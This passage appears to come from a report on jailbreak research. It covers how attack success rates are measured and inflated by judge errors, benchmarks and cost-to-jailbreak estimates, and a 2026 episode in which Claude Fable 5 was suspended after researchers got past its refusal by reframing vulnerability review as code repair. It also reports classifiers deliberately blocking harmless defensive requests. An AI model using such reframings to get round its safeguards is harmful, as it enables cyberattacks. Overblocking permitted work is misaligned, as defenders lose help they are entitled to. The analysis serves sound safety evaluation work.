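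That doesn't quite make the attacks useless, because the two groups used different judges and many of the questions are harmless, such as one about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues think a model would clearly break OpenAI's rules by answering only one of the ten questions about political activities.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test in October 2026 with worse requests. They sent 50 unaltered AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, at an ordinary level of randomness. The model had answered none of them on a single try. Over 100 tries, keyword matching gave an ASR of 100% and a stricter judge gave 50%. One of the researchers looked through the answers and informally estimated the real figure at about 42%.

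Repeated attempts alone can get harmful answers from a model that seems perfectly safe on one try, even if more than half of the apparent successes were worthless. However, these experiments used Llama 2, which came out in 2023, and they are poor evidence of how a recent closed model with filters and account monitoring would respond.

### Judges that make mistakes

Repeated tries also make a judge's mistakes inflate the ASR more. Suppose a model never complies and a judge wrongly reports a success on 5% of tries. With one try per request, the ASR is 5%. With 20 independent tries, a single wrong report counts the whole request as a success, so a paper could report an ASR of $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, for an attack that never worked.

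The true inflation would usually be smaller, because a real judge's mistakes are not fully independent. A judge that labels one refusal correctly will probably label similar ones correctly. But a 5% error rate is good by current standards, since the best judge on one of Mu's two test sets had an error rate of 5.8%.

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) proposes judging each response several times and counting a success only if all the verdicts agree. If the 5% of mistakes were random, requiring three matching verdicts would reduce them to one in 8,000. The method would not catch mistakes that a judge makes every time.

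They applied the same idea to the attacks, to filter out prompts that worked by chance. They tested four attacks, including PAIR and *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, on models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and found that existing jailbreak prompts do not work consistently. How much this matters depends on what the attacker needs. If a prompt works half the time, an attacker who needs a single answer has a 97% chance of getting it within five tries. All five tries succeed only 3% of the time, which is closer to the odds for an attacker who needs help with a long task where every step has to work.

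A judge can also mislead on a single try if it makes different mistakes about different models. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The expected ASR is then

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. On the first model, the judge counts 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured ASR is 46%. On the second, it counts 90% and 30%, so the measured ASR is 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge making different errors on the two models.

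Something similar seems to have happened with closed models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which a rule-based judge gave an attack an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

They recommend that researchers report a judge's errors separately for each model and attack, which papers rarely do. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a technical report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, does so for three closed models. People checked samples of the judge's verdicts and found that it had missed 21 of 85 harmful responses (24.7%) from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The samples from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no harmful responses, so they cannot be used to estimate how many the judge would miss. This problem will become more common as safeguards improve, because well-defended models produce few harmful responses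 to check a judge against.

These problems matter much less when the goal is only to show that a weakness exists, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such work from their argument. If GPT-4 gives one harmful answer in Zulu and a person confirms it, the weakness exists regardless of the ASR.

### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues also showed how much a ranking of eight attacks depends on the judge. They scored the results on three open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) in three ways: by keyword matching, with the classifier that produced the 89% figure in the 2023 paper, and with another open model, Qwen3-30B, which followed StrongREJECT's grading instructions. The table shows each attack's average ASR across the three models.

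| Attack | Keyword matching | 2023 classifier | Qwen3-30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Evolutionary search for wordings | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of compliance | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

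The rare-language attack ranked first under two judges and last under the third. Persuasive rewording ranked seventh under keyword matching and first under Qwen3-30B. The judges also can't be ordered from lenient to strict, because the 2023 classifier classified far more of the rare-language responses as successful than Qwen3-30B did, but none of the responses to nested fiction.

The search settings also affected attack success rates. On Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, repeated rewriting originally had a success rate of 64% and nested fiction 32%. But rewriting had run five separate searches and could collect up to 25 answers per request, while nested fiction had collected one. When Nguyen and colleagues gave nested fiction five answers and limited rewriting to a single search with at most five, nested fiction rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. They could not tell how much of rewriting's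 fall came from fewer answers and how much from fewer starting points.

The experiment is small and includes no closed models, and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat it to see how much the results vary by chance. A more serious problem is that Qwen3-30B, an unvalidated judge, also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR. On Vicuna, it counted the persuasive attack as successful on all 50 requests, four more than keyword matching did, which is odd because a stricter judge should count fewer successes. The persuasive attack's first place is therefore doubtful. The steep fall in the rare-language attack's success rate is much more believable, because many of Vicuna's responses only translated the request.

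### Reporting every variant

A single attack can also have many variants. PAIR, for example, comes with three templates for the attacking model and can run for different numbers of rounds. Papers often report the success rate of the best variant, and later papers treat that rate as the attack's strength.

In May 2026, Maple and colleagues argued that researchers should report how ASR varies across all the variants of an attack they test. They proposed reporting the best and average ASR, along with union coverage, which is the share of requests for which at least one variant worked. They also divide the gap between the best and average ASR by the best, to show how unusual the best result is. They tested these measures on 100 HarmBench requests, using nine variants of PAIR and 36 variants of an attack that teaches the model an invented code.

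| Attack | Target model | Best variant | Average variant | Any variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Invented code | Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Invented code | Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

A paper that reported only the 81% would make the invented code seem five times as effective as its average variant. But it would also understate how vulnerable Mistral 7B is, since someone who tried all 36 variants would have got an answer to every request. An earlier attack that disguises requests as computer code had a similar spread on a closed model. Its ASR on Claude 2 rose from 24% to 74% when the researchers changed only the programming language.

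Maple and colleagues agree that papers should report the best ASR, but they argue that the best single variant still misses requests that other variants can reach, and that a developer who fixes only that variant will leave the model vulnerable to those requests. They are responding to the objection that the best ASR is the one that matters because an attacker will use whatever works best.

They interpret the high union coverage as a sign that different variants succeed on different requests. Their figures don't establish this, because trying more variants also means making more tries. When PAIR ran for one round on Mistral 7B, its three templates worked on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one of them worked on 48%. If each template's successes had been spread randomly across the requests, the expected figure would be 49%. The right comparison would be three runs of the best template,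 which might have done just as well. Union coverage is still useful to a developer, as long as the paper also reports the number of tries.

Existing terms do not always make this difference clear. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" ASR can mean either the share of requests for which any variant works or the ASR of the single best variant. If an attack had ten templates that each worked on a different tenth of the requests, its Top-1 ASR would be 100% by the first definition and 10% by the second.

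### A benchmark that keeps its attacks secret

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has a jailbreak benchmark that compares each model with itself. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmark sends each model the same harmful requests with and without jailbreaks and has the same judge grade both sets of answers. The first complete version came out in October 2026. MLCommons reported that in an earlier version, none of 39 models did as well under attack as in its ordinary safety test.

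The main measure is the resilience gap, the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share of safe responses under attack. If a model is safe 95% of the time on plain requests and 80% of the time under attack, the gap is 15 points. This addresses one fault of the early papers, which counted answers as successful attacks even when the model would have given them without an attack. The gap isn't enough on its own, since a model that answered every harmful request would have a gap of zero. MLCommons therefore also grades models on how often they give unsafe responses.

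The benchmark has 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm, and reports results for 11 attacks on eight open models. MLCommons left out a twelfth attack because the judge could not handle it. On average, the attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7%. The largest increases were in the two categories that models refused most reliably when asked directly. Unsafe responses rose from 1.6% to 16.7% for violent crime and from 3.7% to 17.9% for indiscriminate weapons.

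Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the altered requests. The judge may also have failed to understand some of their replies. Maple, Yucel and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right, though only the first would indicate good safeguards.

The judge is the weakest part of the benchmark. On 859 responses labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. On the benchmark itself, it must have wrongly flagged a far smaller share of the safe responses, but nobody has published that figure. According to the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses would report at least 37.9% of all responses as unsafe even if none were, which is about twice the rate this judge reported under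 attack. MLCommons says the unsafe-response rates are not precise and is working on a better judge for the next version.

MLCommons publishes its categories of attack, its grading rules and the judge's error rates, but only authorised reviewers can see the names of the specific attacks, the altered prompts, the code that produces them, and the models and instructions that make up the judge. It restricts access partly to avoid helping attackers and partly because developers could train their models to pass a public test or score well with a known judge. It also withholds each model's results for each category of harm. A member organisation had suggested publishing such sensitive results only with margins of error, which the current judge is not good enough to provide.

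MLCommons keeps its test secret, unlike *JailbreakBench*, which has a public archive. A secret test should stay useful for longer, but outsiders have to trust MLCommons or get permission to check its work. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the attacks. Independent checks would be especially useful because Maple, Yucel and colleagues could not reproduce some of the success rates in the original papers. Unlike Fang and colleagues, MLCommons used its own models and its own definition of success.

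The secrecy also helps explain why the benchmark covers no closed models. To test them, MLCommons would have to send its prompts to companies that might keep them. Those companies' terms of service may also forbid the test. MLCommons plans to add closed models in later versions.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI did test closed models, and it reported the cost of breaking them in dollars. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built a program that combines known jailbreak techniques and used it to send several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as those that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological or cyber attacks.

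Developing an attack that made Grok 4.5 produce harmful information in every field tested cost $58, and a jailbreak limited to cyber attacks cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its program would probably cost more than $14,000.

A price reflects the attempt budget, which an ASR can hide. An attack that needs 10,000 tries will look expensive even if it eventually works on everything. Researchers still have to decide how to calculate the price. The simplest method is to divide the total spent by the number of jailbreaks found. But if a group spends $10,000 and finds 100 minor variations on one trick, the average of $100 is a poor measure of what it cost to find the trick. FAR.AI's technical report therefore also estimates what an attacker would spend to find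 just one jailbreak.

The price depends on the same kind of judge as an ASR does. If the judge consistently missed 24.7% of Gemini's harmful responses, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 68%, below the three-quarters threshold, and Gemini would look more expensive to break than it is. FAR.AI also notes that the figures assume an attacker with its own program and little expertise. For some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

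Even with these uncertainties, the difference between $58 and $14,000 is too large to attribute to the judge. The prices would be much less useful for ranking Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, since neither was jailbroken.

### Scoring attacks by the defences they improve

All these measures describe how well an attack works or how well a model resists it. In July 2026, Zhou, Lu and colleagues proposed scoring attacks by how much they help a defender (*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*). They build a defence from examples of one or more attacks, test the defended model on held-out jailbreaks, and measure the improvement. Some of their tests also penalise a defence that makes the model refuse harmless requests.

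Credit is harder to divide when a defence uses several attacks, because two of them may reveal the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members. It adds the members one at a time, records how much each one improves the result, and averages those improvements over every possible order.

Suppose attacks A and B exploit the same weakness and C exploits a different one. Training on A, B or both makes a model 30 points safer, while training on C makes it 20 points safer regardless of what else is in the training data.

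| Order in which attacks are added | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 15 | 15 | 20 |

A and B are each more useful alone than C, but C gets the most credit because nothing else can replace it. A defender who could train on only two attacks and picked the two that did best alone, A and B, would gain 30 points. Training on C and either of the others would gain 50.

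In general, for a set $N$ of $n$ attacks, where $v(S)$ is the safety of a model defended with the attacks in $S$, the credit for attack $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the improvement from adding attack $i$ to the attacks in $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the attacks in $S$ come before $i$. With ten attacks there are 1,024 possible sets, and each needs its own defence and test. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested some sets and trained a small model to predict the results for the rest. In an experiment on Qwen2.5 7B, results from 150 to 200 sets were enough for fairly accurate predictions.

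They also tested whether a high ASR means that an attack is useful to defenders. They built a separate defence from each of ten kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B by showing the model examples of the attack before it received a request. They then ranked the attacks twice, once by ASR and once by how well the resulting defence worked. The rank correlation was 0.215, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. This experiment measured how useful each attack was alone, so the 0.215 does not involve Shapley values.

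Role-play attacks, for example, never succeeded against the undefended model, but the defence built from them was the second best. Attacks that add computer-generated text, as GCG does, had the highest attack success rate, at 62%, but the defence built from them ranked seventh.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. With only ten attacks, a correlation of 0.215 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. The defences also scored closer together than their ranks suggest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best scored 0.904, the one built from role-play 0.890, and the one in seventh place 0.846.

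ASR did better in another of their experiments, on Ministral 3 8B. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for defences built from two or four attacks. The score also counts refusals of harmless requests. The undefended model scored 0.196.

| How the attacks were chosen | Two attacks | Four attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random (average) | 0.618 | 0.534 |
| Highest ASR | 0.572 | 0.861 |
| Most useful alone | 0.538 | 0.545 |
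| Zhou and colleagues' search for the best combination | 0.854 | 0.940 |

Choosing two attacks by ASR worked slightly worse than choosing them at random, but choosing four by ASR worked far better than random and was not very far behind the best result. Searching for a good combination worked best in both cases, which supports Zhou and colleagues' view that an attack's usefulness depends on which other attacks the defender has.

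All the real models in these experiments were open and had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The method also works only for defences that learn from examples of attacks, so it can't be used on safeguards that don't change in response to known attacks. For a closed model, only the developer could calculate the scores. OpenAI or Anthropic could do this with published attacks and their own training methods, and the results would help show which papers had been useful to them.

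The Shapley value probably gives new papers too much credit. In the example with three attacks, A and B share the credit equally, even if B appeared two years after A and taught defenders nothing new. A stricter test for reviewers would be to measure how much B adds to a defence that already uses A and C, which in this case is zero. The same test could be applied to the 57 attacks that Iyer and colleagues filed under PAIR's approach, many of which may overlap as completely as A and B do.

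## 2023 to 2026: press coverage, government use and a model suspended over a jailbreak

One argument for publishing jailbreaks is that they teach people how easily a chatbot's safeguards can fail. Testing this would require polling the public, before and after the papers appeared, on whether a chatbot can be talked into answering a forbidden request. Neither of the two polls in CyberScoop's June 2026 news story *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* covered that question. In a Johns Hopkins University poll that May, 75% of respondents wanted laws requiring disclosure when people interact with a chatbot, and 68% wanted labels on AI content. In a global survey of 18,000 people, the four biggest worries were misinformation, deepfakes, help for criminal hackers and help for terrorists making weapons.

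Refusal training is supposed to prevent the last two, so some of these people may doubt it works. Others may be thinking of models with no safeguards, or may never have thought about safeguards. Neither poll can show that the papers changed anyone's mind.

The papers' influence on people who advise governments is easier to trace. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains jailbreaks with a figure from the study by Shen and colleagues but uses none of the study's measurements. Its evidence about current products comes from Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers and from the automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026.

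CNAS also writes that closed models had been difficult to jailbreak before that attack because outsiders could not see their parameters. But Chao and colleagues had jailbroken GPT-4 in 2023 without seeing its parameters. Closed models were difficult to jailbreak in 2026 largely because developers had since put classifiers around them.

When CNAS published this on 26 June 2026, one of the most capable commercial models had already been off the market for two weeks because of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon made the finding that led to the suspension, and nobody has linked it to a university paper.

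### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity, and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so Fable 5's safeguards had to stop the public from using the same abilities.

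According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. They also block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would annoy users.

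Because of the margin, someone can get past a classifier and still obtain nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and also uses the term for some jailbreaks that get responses to ambiguous requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic is most worried about universal jailbreaks.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), internal and outside testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the release. Anthropic said none had found a universal jailbreak. However, CNAS, citing Fable 5's model card, reports that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. CNAS does not say how many kinds of request the jailbreak worked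 for, so both accounts may be right.

### What Amazon's researchers did

The best public description of the experiment comes from Katie Moussouris, a critic of the government's response. She runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports, and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says that Anthropic showed her the research paper privately and asked for her opinion.

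The researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus to review open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then presented the task as repairing the code, and used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

Moussouris does not consider this a bypass. People who defend software find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she argued that removing the model's ability to help with this would make it worse at defence and much less useful to them.

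Anthropic was less dismissive in its 30 June account, calling the technique a bypass and saying that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris mentions only test scripts. Both may be describing the same code, since a script that tests a fix often has to trigger the original flaw.

Anthropic then tried the tasks on other models and found that many less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it lists for the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

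That is a strong argument about the results in the report, because an attacker gains little from a jailbreak if a weaker model can do the same job. But a task that Haiku 4.5 can do is too easy to show how much more the technique might have unlocked. A better test would have used targets that Mythos 5 can exploit and weaker models cannot, but Anthropic's post does not report such a test.

Moussouris's assessment deserves weight because she had read the paper and seemed to be the only outside expert who had. But Anthropic chose her, and she already had reason to distrust this kind of regulation. She had spent years helping to renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control agreement, after its 2013 rules on "intrusion software" accidentally covered ordinary defensive work.

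### From release to suspension and back

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the day of the suspension from anonymous sources on both sides. Together with Anthropic's posts, it gives this sequence, in US Eastern time:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about its findings |
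| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
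| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |

The directive barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the two models, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone, which the directive had not ordered. Its other models stayed available.

Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Export controls were an odd way to deal with a faulty safeguard, because the order would have let any American keep using the jailbreak if Anthropic had been able to check nationality.

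### What the government said

The directive gave no details of the security concern, so the government's case comes mostly from officials speaking to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which broke the story, quotes an official as saying that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and that Anthropic would not pause the release. White House AI adviser David Sacks later gave a similar account in public, saying that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

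A senior official used the word "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Several people told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

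People close to Anthropic disputed much of this. They told reporters that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection, that the first call included no details of the threat, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been at a wellness retreat. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic was willing to repair the safeguard but not to withdraw the model over a flaw it considered minor. According to Nolan, Amodei argued in the calls that the bypass was narrow.

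Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence officials had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised the matter with the company.

### Why narrow and universal mattered

Anthropic objected mainly to the standard the government seemed to be applying. In a passage quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), the company said a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not be grounds for recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It added that applying that standard to everyone would essentially stop leading developers from releasing new models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

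The jailbreak papers support Anthropic here, since a rule against any jailbreak would prohibit nearly all model releases. A rule against universal jailbreaks would also be very hard to meet. In April 2026, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS.

OpenAI may have blocked that jailbreak, but the contrast still suggests that officials cared less about how many requests a jailbreak worked for than about how capable the model behind the safeguards was. They told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none exceeded the level of Mythos, and that any future model that reached that level would have to go through the administration.

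That argument has some merit. A narrow jailbreak of a model that can break into well-defended systems could do more harm than a universal jailbreak of a much weaker one. Officials also had to decide quickly, and a small flaw in a new safeguard might have been the first sign of a larger one. But the argument depends on the jailbreak giving access to abilities that other models lack, and neither Amazon's experiment, as Moussouris described it, nor anything the government released showed that it did.

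Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They wrote that models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good", and that other commercial and open models could reproduce the reported results. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper. The letter is therefore good evidence of how the field regarded the order and of what other models can do, but it adds little about the experiment.

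Some critics were more worried about the process. Democratic senator Mark Warner accepted that restricting exports of advanced models might sometimes be justified, but wanted Congress to set clear and consistent rules. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage companies from being open with the government about their models. Companies have less reason to share a small finding if they expect to lose a product over it.

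### What readers learned about the jailbreak

Anyone following the story in the news would have met several different versions of what the researchers had achieved:

| Account | Description of the finding |
| --- | --- |
| Axios, 12 June | A company claimed that it had jailbroken Mythos |
| Axios, 13 June | Amazon jailbroke the model and reached parts of Mythos that threaten national security |
| Nolan, 14 June | Fable 5 gave information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have restricted |
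| Fox Business | A workaround opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model |
| CyberScoop | No outside research had bypassed the safeguards around hacking |
| Anthropic, 30 June | A bypass gave access to routine defensive work |

Fox Business described what amounts to a universal jailbreak for hacking, which is far from what either Moussouris, who had read the paper, or Anthropic describes. CyberScoop understated the result, if Anthropic's later account is right, because the researchers had got the model to do something the classifiers were meant to block and had obtained one working demonstration of an exploit. Nolan was more careful than either, but readers could not tell from the phrase "information about cyberattacks" whether that information would help an attacker.

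The reported number of successful attackers also seems to have grown as the story was retold. Axios reported that at least five other companies had called officials. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found the workaround, and CNAS wrote that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model. CyberScoop mentioned Amazon and one other researcher. Anthropic's explanation covers only Amazon's report, so it doesn't settle whether the other companies had found anything themselves or had called to discuss Amazon's finding.

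Many readers must have learned from this that the safeguards on a leading model could fail. They had much less chance of learning how badly these safeguards had failed, which was the subject of the academic arguments about empty jailbreaks and attack success rates. The story also reached people with no interest in jailbreaks. Politicians in France and Britain took it as a warning about relying on American technology, and former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity that somebody else can switch off.

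### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and over the next two weeks it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It also trained a new classifier that it says now blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is accurate, she was wrong about the first part, although the figure covers only one way of disguising the request. She was right about the second part, because Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. In a follow-up post, Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders.

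Government researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the earlier safeguards, whose failure had led to the suspension, and the changed ones. According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. The only account of their opinion comes from Anthropic, the company whose safeguards they were testing.

The government also wanted promises about future conduct. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). He described the talks as a way to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

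Anthropic's own list is more specific. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards. It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks, share the safeguards it builds in response, and supply staff and computing power for government tests. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation. These measures give government testers even more of the access that university researchers lack.

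### Grading the next one

The suspension also led to the severity scale that Anthropic began drafting with other companies. CNAS proposed a similar scale for the government, but replaced the ease-of-use criterion with depth, which is whether a jailbreak keeps working throughout a long conversation or a long task by an AI agent.

CNAS also proposes that government agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models before deciding what to do. The response could then range from a patch to checking users' identities to withdrawing the model. If officials had followed that process with Fable 5, they could have checked for themselves whether weaker models gave the same answers.

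If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon technique would score low on the company's scale for added ability and number of tasks, and probably fairly low for ease of attack, since the researchers had to do several steps by hand. Its score for how easily someone could find out about it would have risen during June. Few people knew of the technique when Amazon called the White House, but a description was publicly available online within days of the suspension, weeks before Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale with a classifier to block it.
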